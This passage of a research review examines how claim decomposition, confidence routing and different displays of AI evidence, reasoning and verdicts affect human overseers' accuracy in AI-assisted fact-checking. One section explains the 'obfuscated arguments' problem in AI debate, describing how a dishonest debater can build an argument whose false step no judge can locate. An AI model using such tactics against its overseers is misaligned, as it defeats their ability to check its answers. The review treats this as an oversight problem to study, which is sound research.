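Under a majority rule the system would accept 99% of true claims but reject only 5% of claims with one false part.

If half of all claims are true and the other half each have one false part, about three in ten rejected claims will be true, so the 93% can falsely reassure someone who sees only the verdicts. Acceptances are much more reliable, since 90% of accepted claims will be true. To accept 90% of true claims, the system would have to judge each part correctly 97.9% of the time.

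An overseer who sees the parts can correct most of these errors with few checks. If they recheck only the flagged parts, and their checks are always correct, they will accept every true claim and reject 90% of the claims with a false part. This takes an average of 0.5 checks per true claim and 1.3 per claim with a false part. An overseer who sees only the word "false" may have to check all five parts.

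Real errors are rarely independent. If the system relies on one bad source for all five parts, it may get them all wrong together, and it will then accept more than 59% of true claims. Still, the same pattern appears in practice. *TriQua* (2026) describes a system that splits claims into facts with qualifiers. The system did better than most other splitters, but a model that judged whole claims directly did best overall, mainly because the splitting system wrongly rejected more of the supported claims. It rejected a whole claim if even one part was refuted.

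### When splitting helps a machine

In most experiments on splitting questions, a model judges the parts and no human reader sees them, so we can only infer what the results mean for human overseers.

Hu and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They took short claims from Wikipedia and PolitiFact and longer answers from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, split them with three methods, searched for evidence on each part and had a model judge it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. These are some of the results, with the judging models in order of strength within each kind of text:

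| Text | Judging model | Unsplit | Split, across three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |

Splitting tended to help weak judges and hurt strong ones. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that parts are easier to judge than wholes, but splitting adds errors of its own, and each extra search may turn up something misleading. In an invented example, bad searches spoil 5% of judgements without splitting, and bad searches and bad splits together spoil 20% with it. A weak judge who is 60% accurate on whole claims and 80% accurate on parts would go from 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, to 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. A strong judge who is 85% accurate on wholes and 92% accurate on parts would fall from 81% to 74%.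 Hu and colleagues didn't measure these error rates, and their formula leaves out how a judge's own errors add up over several parts.

They tested the idea by making texts longer or shorter. When they added the preceding sentences to the Wikipedia claims, splitting no longer lowered accuracy and raised it by up to one percentage point. This is weak evidence because accuracy was by then only about 56%, and because they kept the original labels, which would be wrong wherever an added sentence was unsupported. In a larger and more convincing test, they built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and told a model to split each into a fixed number of parts. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of accepted texts that were supported with the share of supported texts that the system accepted. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For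 texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

If people are like these models, a breakdown will help most when a non-expert is checking a long answer, and least when an expert is checking a single sentence. It should also have no more parts than the text has sentences. But a human overseer doesn't have to combine the parts mechanically, and may notice a bad split that a model would accept.

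Hu and colleagues also looked at cases the system got right before splitting and wrong after it, and found four kinds of error in the splits: missing context, ambiguous parts, too many parts and changed meaning. When they had a model look for these errors and revise the split, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for FactScore, the method that splits most finely, but by only one point for VeriScore. An overseer could check the split for these errors before reading any sub-answers.

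The best size for each part also depends on who is judging. Lu and colleagues found that one model was most confident when each part contained two facts rather than one. Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter partly on whether its parts led a judging model to the right verdict. Their splitter produced eight parts per text on average, compared with 23 for FactScore, and F1 was about six points higher. Nobody seems to have measured what size suits a human judge.

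### A result in favour of splitting

Tran and colleagues report better results. They used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, to split claims and, after further training, to judge them, on five public collections of claims:

| Collection | Unsplit | CREDENCE split | FactScore split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (public health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
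| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Their split worked better than judging the whole claim in all five tests, while FactScore's split did worse than no split in three. The gains were largest where the judge had been doing badly, which fits what Hu and colleagues found. On FEVER, where the judge was already right 90% of the time, splitting added almost nothing.

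The gain of 26 points on SciFact is probably not all due to splitting. Of the 188 claims, 124 were false, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 66%, well above the unsplit result. If Tran and colleagues rejected a claim whenever any part was refuted, that rule alone would have made the system reject more claims and raised its score. They attribute the gain to claims in which a false part is hidden among true ones, but they found that only 12% of the claims join separate assertions with a conjunction.

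Even so, people as well as models can miss a false part of a claim when the other parts are true. Tran and colleagues describe two claims that differ only in whether a gene variant's effects *delay* or *cause* the loss of certain nerve cells. The model accepted both when it judged each claim whole, but accepted one and rejected the other after the claims were split into parts. A human reader who recognises most of a long technical sentence might well miss the verb too.

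### Evidence for each part

Splitting a claim does little good if every part comes with the same pile of documents. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this with 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during five breaking news events. A language model split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the fewest sentences in the news coverage that justified the label. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whole claims from different combinations of this material:

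| What the model saw besides the claim | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

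Only the third row is clearly better than the first. The last row is the most worrying because many real systems also label the parts themselves and don't match evidence to them. Matched evidence seems to have limited the damage from wrong labels. This suggests that an overseer should see each sub-answer with the few sentences it is based on. Matched evidence probably matters even more for people, who can't reread the same ten articles for every part.

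Balanced accuracy in the third row is also surprisingly low. The model had the correct answer to every part and the evidence for each, but it scored only 66% on the whole claims. The parts may have left out something that mattered, or the model may have combined the answers badly. Either way, an overseer who has confirmed every part still has to check whether the verdict follows from them.

Akhter and colleagues conclude that a system should use the label "unverified" when it is unsure, because a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. They compared Qwen's labels with those of a more cautious model, which labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. The cautious model was much worse at labelling, but its labels led to nearly the same final F1 as Qwen's (0.584 compared with 0.596) when each sub-claim had its own evidence. This gives their conclusion some support,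 but the cautious model's result varied widely between runs, and it recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims. "Unverified" is probably more useful to a person than to a machine, because a person can look for more evidence.

### Keeping the whole claim in view

Roy Dipta and Ferraro gave a reasoning model the claim, the evidence and a list of questions to think through, and the model returned a single verdict rather than separate ones to recombine. Across scientific and Wikipedia claims and three versions of the instructions, the questions raised balanced accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Rewriting the questions to remove presuppositions added only a quarter of a point more, and on the Wikipedia claims it lowered accuracy under two of the three versions. These figures show that most of the benefit came from asking questions at all, although Roy Dipta and Ferraro say that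 removing presuppositions helped consistently.

When they had a model answer each question separately first, accuracy often fell, and they suspect that wrong intermediate answers misled the final judgement. Splitting may have helped their capable models, when it had hurt the stronger judges in Hu and colleagues' experiments, because the questions directed attention while leaving the claim whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes splitting the claim to find evidence, then scoring each piece of evidence against the full claim. An overseer's screen could similarly show the original sentence beside the parts. Removing presuppositions may also matter more for people than these averages suggest, since someone asked which film won may never wonder whether there was a ceremony.

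### Arguments with a mistake nobody can find

In all these cases, an overseer with enough time could find the faulty part. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments where that isn't so. Barnes and Christiano were testing debate, a proposal for overseeing AI in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides. The debaters split an argument into parts, pick a disputed part, and split that again until they reach a statement small enough for the judge to assess without reading the rest. In tests where people played the debaters and argued about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

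To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim supports their answer, then defend the sub-claim the same way, and so on. They don't need to know which steps are false. Their opponent doesn't know either, and can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

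Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but not which ones. In a slightly adapted version of their example, the dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors and argues for this in two parts, saying that there is no factor in the lower half of the range where the smallest one must lie, and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could keep halving the range until they found the factor, a problem far too hard for any computer at the time.

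A dishonest critic can say "there must be a mistake somewhere" about a sound argument, so the judge can't distrust every long argument that draws this objection. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in a hundred is false, an overseer who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or if it would take many false steps to overturn it. With twenty false steps in a hundred, ten random checks would find at least one about 90% of the time.

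A fact-check with five parts is short enough to search for errors. Finding them becomes a serious problem when an AI system supports its answer with hundreds of steps that each look fine.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reply. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, the estimator can still give its steps low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

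Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if it can find a *stable* breakdown of the claim. In a stable breakdown, small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and they have since corrected it. The proofs assume that human judgements on the smallest questions are reliable.

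A long chain of essential steps is unstable because a small change in the likelihood of each step can greatly change the likelihood of the conclusion. If an argument needs thirty independent steps, and each is 99% likely to be right, the conclusion is 74% likely. If each is 96% likely to be right, the conclusion is only 29% likely, and few people can tell 96% certainty from 99%. If a conclusion instead needs any three of five independent studies to be sound, it is 94% likely when each study is 80% likely to be sound, and still 92% likely when each is 77% likely to be sound.

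The method rejects true claims that have no stable breakdown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method can't distinguish a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. Their result is purely theoretical and doesn't show how many of the claims people care about have stable breakdowns.

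## Choosing what to show: verdict, reasoning or evidence

When a system splits a claim, finds evidence and judges each part, its designer has to decide how much of that work to show the overseer. In a Google DeepMind experiment that first appeared in October 2025, Jain and colleagues kept the AI system the same and changed only what people saw of it. People who saw the evidence without the AI's conclusions did best, at least until they had some practice.

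### What the assistant produces

Jain and colleagues built the assistant by training a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that people had written in a fixed format. A program rejected any check that broke the format, for example if an explanation cited no evidence or a quotation didn't match the search results word for word. An overseer could therefore trust that the quotations were genuine, but not that the websites were reliable.

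Jain and colleagues illustrate the output with a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C. The assistant splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs each day. It searches separately for strawberries and for the recommended daily amount. It then picks out quotations from the results, including statements that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. Finally, it explains why the evidence supports each claim, labels both claims and the whole sentence accurate, and gives its confidence as 95%. The output has five layers: the search results, the quoted evidence, the reasoning, the judgements (the labels "accurate" and "inaccurate") and the confidence.

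The 1,918 sentences in the experiment came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated the majority label as correct. A newer assistant would score differently, so the comparisons between displays matter more than the absolute figures.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Before testing any displays, Jain and colleagues had 475 crowd workers rate all the sentences without the assistant. Taking a majority vote on each sentence raised their accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, still well below the AI's 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore routed sentences by confidence, keeping the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and using the majority vote otherwise.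 This raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant gain over the AI alone.

The published percentages show why the gain was small. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were in the 280 low-confidence sentences. Routing is efficient, since it sends people 47% of the mistakes in only 15% of the sentences, but the other 125 mistakes never reach a person. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. At the workers' average speed, and with 5.5 ratings per sentence, rating the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours and get 30 more sentences right than the AI alone, or one for every two hours of work.

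Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the result may be overstated. Jain also led two follow-ups that set their thresholds on separate data, and in both, routing brought little or no gain in accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Accuracy was 69.3% with routing and 68.9% with the AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items and tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and raters. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

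In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and the AI model Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. A router that chose the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But Sonnet's confidence was a poor guide to which items people could have corrected. Its stated confidence would be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Routing probably worked better in the DeepMind experiment for two reasons that Jain and colleagues give: the assistant's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI.

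### Nine displays compared

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could help people with the low-confidence sentences. It was unclear whether it would, because the AI was less accurate than people on these sentences. They divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw a different display. All the workers could do their own research online.

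These results for the 280 sentences are averages for individual raters, so they are lower than a majority vote's would be. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
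| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Clearly worse |
| Debate: two full checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(One of Jain and colleagues' captions gives 69.3% for no assistance, but only 67.3% fits their other figures.)

Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly raised accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong, perhaps because raters could still use the quotations when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Claim-by-claim reasoning with judgements raised accuracy even more when the AI was right, but lowered it by about as much when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw this reasoning were worse at catching the AI's mistakes than raters who saw nothing from the AI, despite several on-screen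 warnings that the information could be misleading.

The four displays not in the table help show what made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. Raters did significantly worse when they saw the AI's overall judgement together with either its reasoning or its confidence. Their accuracy also fell when they saw the judgement alone, or reasoning without judgements, but these drops were smaller and could have been due to chance. People seem to find a wrong judgement easier to reject when it comes without reasons or a confidence percentage.

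The case for showing evidence is weaker than the case against showing full reasoning. The gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If nine useless displays were each compared with no assistance, the chance that at least one would do that well by luck would be nearly one in five. Evidence did significantly better than only two other displays, debate and judgements with confidence. The harm from showing reasoning with judgements had a p-value below 0.001, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

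The debate display gave raters one full check arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. Raters no longer adopted the AI's mistakes, but the AI also didn't help them when it was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored the display, which had twice as much text as the next longest. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. The result is weak evidence about the longer, back-and-forth debates that Barnes and Christiano tested.

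Paying people to be accurate didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among raters without the assistant, this raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still repeated its mistakes. All nine displays also slowed raters down, and showing only search results slowed them the most.

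### The same pattern with an older model

Two years earlier, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found much the same thing with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Half of the claims they used were true, and all came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool people. Each of 80 crowd workers judged 20 claims, with 16 workers assigned to each display. The passages were ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the explanation was a short paragraph that included a verdict.

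| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took about one minute per claim with explanations compared with two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. Adding the passages didn't help significantly, even though people spent long enough on each claim to have read them.

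When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in about 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. One claim, deliberately worded oddly, was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and that his body was then taken to New York for burial. The model called this false, but then said that he had died in Massachusetts and lay in a cemetery in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. A wrong explanation that is consistent lacks this clue. When the model had to defend the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins (he was fifth), it repeated that he was third. Some participants believed it, even though they could also see the opposing argument.

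Whether evidence or a full explanation is better depends on how often the AI is right. In Si and colleagues' figures, people are 8 points more accurate with an explanation than with passages when the AI is right, and 19 points less accurate when it is wrong. If *a* is the share of claims on which the AI is right, explanations are better when 8*a* is greater than 19(1 − *a*), or when *a* is above about 70%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 74% for Jain and colleagues' comparison of evidence with reasoning and judgements. Their AI was right on only 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and evidence worked better there, as expected.

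On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time. If raters reacted to the displays the same way there, they would be right about 83% of the time with reasoning and judgements and 78% with evidence. Both would be less accurate than accepting the AI's ratings without looking. Reasoning with judgements therefore seems to help people most on the claims that least need checking.

### How much of the gain was practice

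The most accurate method in the DeepMind experiment combined routing with the evidence display. Jain and colleagues needed several ratings per sentence to take a majority vote, so they showed the search results and quoted evidence to another 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Using the AI's own ratings for the rest brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than routing with unassisted people.

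The evidence probably didn't produce all of that two-point gain. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the experiment, while many of the 264 people may have taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised these participants' accuracy.

A later wave supports this suspicion. The raters came from the same pool but were by then more practised, and Jain and colleagues collected new ratings with and without the assistant. Unassisted individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the low-confidence ones, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with reasoning, judgements and confidence, lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences to 70.0%. When Jain and colleagues combined each group's majority vote with the AI's confident ratings, the results were:

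| What practised raters saw | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the assistant's searches no longer prevented many mistakes. Its conclusions could still mislead them. An editor who checks a claim once a month may be more like the beginners, whom the evidence helped, while a professional fact-checker may be more like the practised raters. In both waves, people did no better with the AI's full reasoning and judgements than with its evidence alone.

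### Splitting for the search rather than the screen

The claim-by-claim reasoning caused the harm, but the evidence display also depended on breaking claims into parts, so these results don't clearly count against splitting. In the strawberry example, the assistant looked up the recommended daily amount of vitamin C because it had made that amount part of a separate claim. A person who searched only for strawberries and vitamin C might have found that strawberries contain some and stopped there. People who saw only the quotations benefited from the split without seeing the judgements that came from it.

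This suggests that splitting can help a machine find evidence even when showing people its judgement of each part doesn't help them. Jain and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove this, since they didn't test an assistant that searched without splitting the sentence first. They also didn't test a screen that lists each sub-claim with its own quotations and leaves the judging to the overseer. Their evidence display was a single numbered list for the whole sentence. Their display of reasoning without judgements was closer to such a screen, but it included explanations of whether each claim was accurate, so raters could easily work out the verdict. Akhter and colleagues found that a model did better when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, so showing people evidence this way seems worth trying.

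The follow-ups tested other ways of showing people the parts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break a question into subtasks and answer them, then asked people to answer the ones on which its confidence was below 80%. The model combined all the answers into a final one. On questions where the model had been least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points on a test of searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think the model had split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether someone in it was being deceptive. These figures come from at most about 30 questions per test, so the sizes of the gains are very uncertain.

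Shi and colleagues used a similar method on a larger scale, with Google's Gemini filling in the subtasks it was confident about. On questions that Gemini had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with the subtasks. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini had got right, so their average improved slightly even though they became worse at correcting the AI. In one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people had little to do except review its answers.

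Offering several possible answers had much the same effect. In another of Shi and colleagues' conditions, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. The share of Sonnet's mistakes that people corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right one. They didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so the reasons probably persuaded them.

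Neither follow-up tested quoted evidence without answers, the one display that worked in the DeepMind experiment, and Shi and colleagues' assistants couldn't search the web. The follow-ups therefore don't contradict that result, but they make it less likely that the damage from the AI's conclusions was specific to one system. They also don't settle what happens when people have to judge every part themselves, as in the experiment by He and colleagues.

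### Evidence that people open

Evidence can help overseers only if they look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowd workers eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. Participants had five minutes for each claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

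The groups differed only in the explanation they saw. In one example, the claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this false. One group read an explanation of the verdict, which said that the claim misrepresented a quotation about badly placed windmills and that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy within three years. Another group read about the AI's uncertainty, including which passages agreed or conflicted with the claim. The last group saw only a sentence giving the verdict and the certainty score, which was 31% in this case.

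| | Explanation of the uncertainty | Explanation of the verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Accepted the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts, though the study was too small to rule out modest differences. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations needn't cause over-reliance when people also have the evidence. That is plausible, particularly since their explanations quoted the evidence and people could compare the two. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way. But every group had both the verdict and the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence helped, or whether people would have done better without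 the verdict. It therefore doesn't conflict with the DeepMind result, where the comparison group saw nothing from the AI.

Participants still accepted a third of the wrong verdicts and rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. Rejecting a verdict only meant choosing to do more research, which they didn't then have to do. An overseer with a long queue of claims would have a stronger reason to accept doubtful verdicts.

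The more surprising result is how much people used the evidence. Across all three groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, between about 7% and 28% of people clicked on the links that an AI system gave as its sources. They offer three explanations:

- The documents opened beside the claim, so nobody had to leave the page and find the relevant passage on an unfamiliar website.
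- The explanations referred to the documents by number, which told people what to look for. This can't be the main reason, since people without an explanation opened the most documents.
- A fact-checking task may have felt more serious than ordinary question-answering. But the 7% figure comes from questions about health, so serious subjects don't always make people click.

The design of the task probably helped as well. Each claim came with only two documents, participants had up to five minutes and little else to do, and "do more research" was one of the two answers. In an early trial, people who had to say whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question. People who use a chatbot in the middle of other work have less time, and no one asks them afterwards what they based their decision on. The 64% figure is therefore better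 as evidence that easy access matters than as a forecast of how often people would open documents elsewhere. It also includes documents that participants opened but may not have read closely.

People who trusted the AI less relied more on the evidence, though the link was fairly weak. Warren and colleagues had left out source names so that familiar ones wouldn't sway people, and many participants complained. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and others took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although unreliable sources can use statistics too. An overseer's screen should probably name the source beside each quotation, as Jain and colleagues' assistant did by giving web addresses. None of these displays included a rating of evidence quality, such as GRADE's.

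### What experts gain from an explanation

Most of these participants were crowd workers. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowd workers with 27 journalists. Everyone judged eight news items, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the ratings themselves and deliberately made two of the eight wrong. Some participants saw only the rating, while others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability score or a short written explanation.

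| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The AI alone scored 75%, so crowd workers with its help did better than either the workers or the AI alone. With written explanations, the workers did almost as well as the journalists. But people had written those explanations, partly from professional fact-checks, to imitate what an ideal system might produce. A real system's explanations could be less accurate and less clear.

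Both groups agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong, and the journalists were much less likely than the crowd workers to accept its wrong answers. The AI was less accurate than the journalists, so they had little to gain from its advice. The 27 journalists were split across three versions of the system, with at most ten in each, so we can't tell from this study which display suits experts best.

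Explanations made the system seem more useful and easier to understand, and made crowd workers trust it more. An overseer may therefore like an explanation and still follow a wrong verdict. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, analysed what appear to be the same data and concluded that explanations didn't consistently improve performance. Among participants who saw only a rating, 20.3% asked how the AI had reached it, compared with 8.3% of those who had a written explanation. But when asked how they usually decide whether an article is reliable, about 69% of participants mentioned the reputation of its source. They also most often wanted the screen to include more information about the source, such as the article's publisher and a link to the original.

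## Having the overseer work through each step

A designer can have overseers judge each part of a claim before they see the AI's assessment of it, instead of showing them a finished breakdown. The most direct test of this against a plain verdict is the experiment by He and colleagues that the buffalo claim came from, which had 233 crowd workers. On average, the workers who got only a verdict did best.

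### Four ways to give the same advice

The claims came from a public collection based on Wikipedia. The AI system used GPT-3.5 to split each claim into three sub-claims, fetched three documents for each one, and had a smaller model judge it. It was right on 67.7% of the 1,127 claims it had split in three, and He and colleagues picked ten on which it was right seven times. Everyone first worked from the documents alone, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer of true or false. There were four groups:

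- *Verdict only.* People read all nine documents on one page, judged the whole claim and then saw the AI's verdict.
- *Breakdown shown.* People did the same, but the verdict came with the AI's three sub-claims and its answer to each.
- *Steps worked.* People judged the sub-claims one at a time, each with its own three documents. They then saw the verdict, with the AI's answers to the sub-claims beside their own.
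- *Steps worked, documents rated.* People also rated how far each document supported or contradicted the sub-claim, which was meant to make them read more carefully.

In the table, a low RAIR again means under-reliance and a low RSR over-reliance.

| Group | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71% | 80% | 60% | 73% |
| Breakdown shown | 67% | 83% | 54% | 47% |
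| Steps worked | 66% | 75% | 48% | 65% |
| Steps worked, documents rated | 62% | 72% | 52% | 46% |

The AI alone would have scored 70%. The differences in RAIR could be due to chance, but the low RSR in the second and fourth rows is statistically significant. People who saw the AI's answer to each part gave up their own right answers more often than people who saw only its verdict. He and colleagues also say the breakdown significantly raised agreement with the AI, but their list of significant differences doesn't include the rise from 80% to 83%.

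Working through the steps restored most of the lost RSR. Rating the documents as well seems to have been too much for participants, who reported significantly more mental effort than any other group and more frustration than the verdict-only group. The group that worked through the steps without rating documents didn't report significantly more mental effort, so the extra judgements alone can't explain why it also did worse than the verdict-only group.

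### Where the steps helped and where they hurt

He et al. conclude that working through the steps helps when the AI's advice is misleading. They don't report average accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so the averages in the last two rows were calculated for this report from their results for each claim.

| | Verdict only | Breakdown shown | Steps worked | Steps worked, documents rated |
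|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmond claim (true, AI said false) | 33.3% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Moth claim (false, AI said true) | 9.3% | 8.3% | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| Travelling Church claim (false, AI said true) | 59.3% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 43.9% |
| Average, three claims with wrong advice | 34.0% | 24.4% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| Average, seven claims with right advice | 86.5% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 74.4% |

When the advice was wrong, having overseers work through the steps made no difference on average compared with giving them a plain verdict. It helped considerably on the claim about a species of moth, but did serious harm on the claim about Belmond, the company once called Orient Express. It helped by less than four points, or about two people, on the claim about the Travelling Church, a group of emigrants who crossed the Cumberland Gap. Considered separately, the moth and Belmond differences would each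 arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so both are probably real.

The paper's conclusion is better supported when the comparison is with people who saw the breakdown without working through it. People who worked through the steps were ten points more accurate than that group when the AI's advice was wrong, and barely less accurate on the Belmond claim. Judging the parts first seems to protect people from being misled by the AI's answers to those parts, which is useful only if they will see those answers.

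Unlike the other two claims, the Belmond claim was true. On the five false claims, accuracy was 66.3% when people saw only a verdict and 69.4% when they worked through the steps. On the five true claims, it fell from 75.2% to 62.9%. People who worked through the steps were more likely to answer "false", whether or not the AI was right. This helps when the AI wrongly says "true" but hurts when it wrongly says "false". This is a conjecture, since the AI wrongly said "false" about only one claim, but it is what one would expect if people reject a claim when they doubt any part of it, because judging three parts gives them three chances to find a doubtful one.

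Overseers who work through each part of a claim will often find an error that isn't there. The people who did this, with or without rating documents, judged 73% of the parts correctly. If their errors had been independent, and they had accepted a claim only when they judged all three parts true, they would have accepted 39% of true claims (0.73³). They did better than that, presumably because they also had the AI's advice and didn't combine their answers mechanically.

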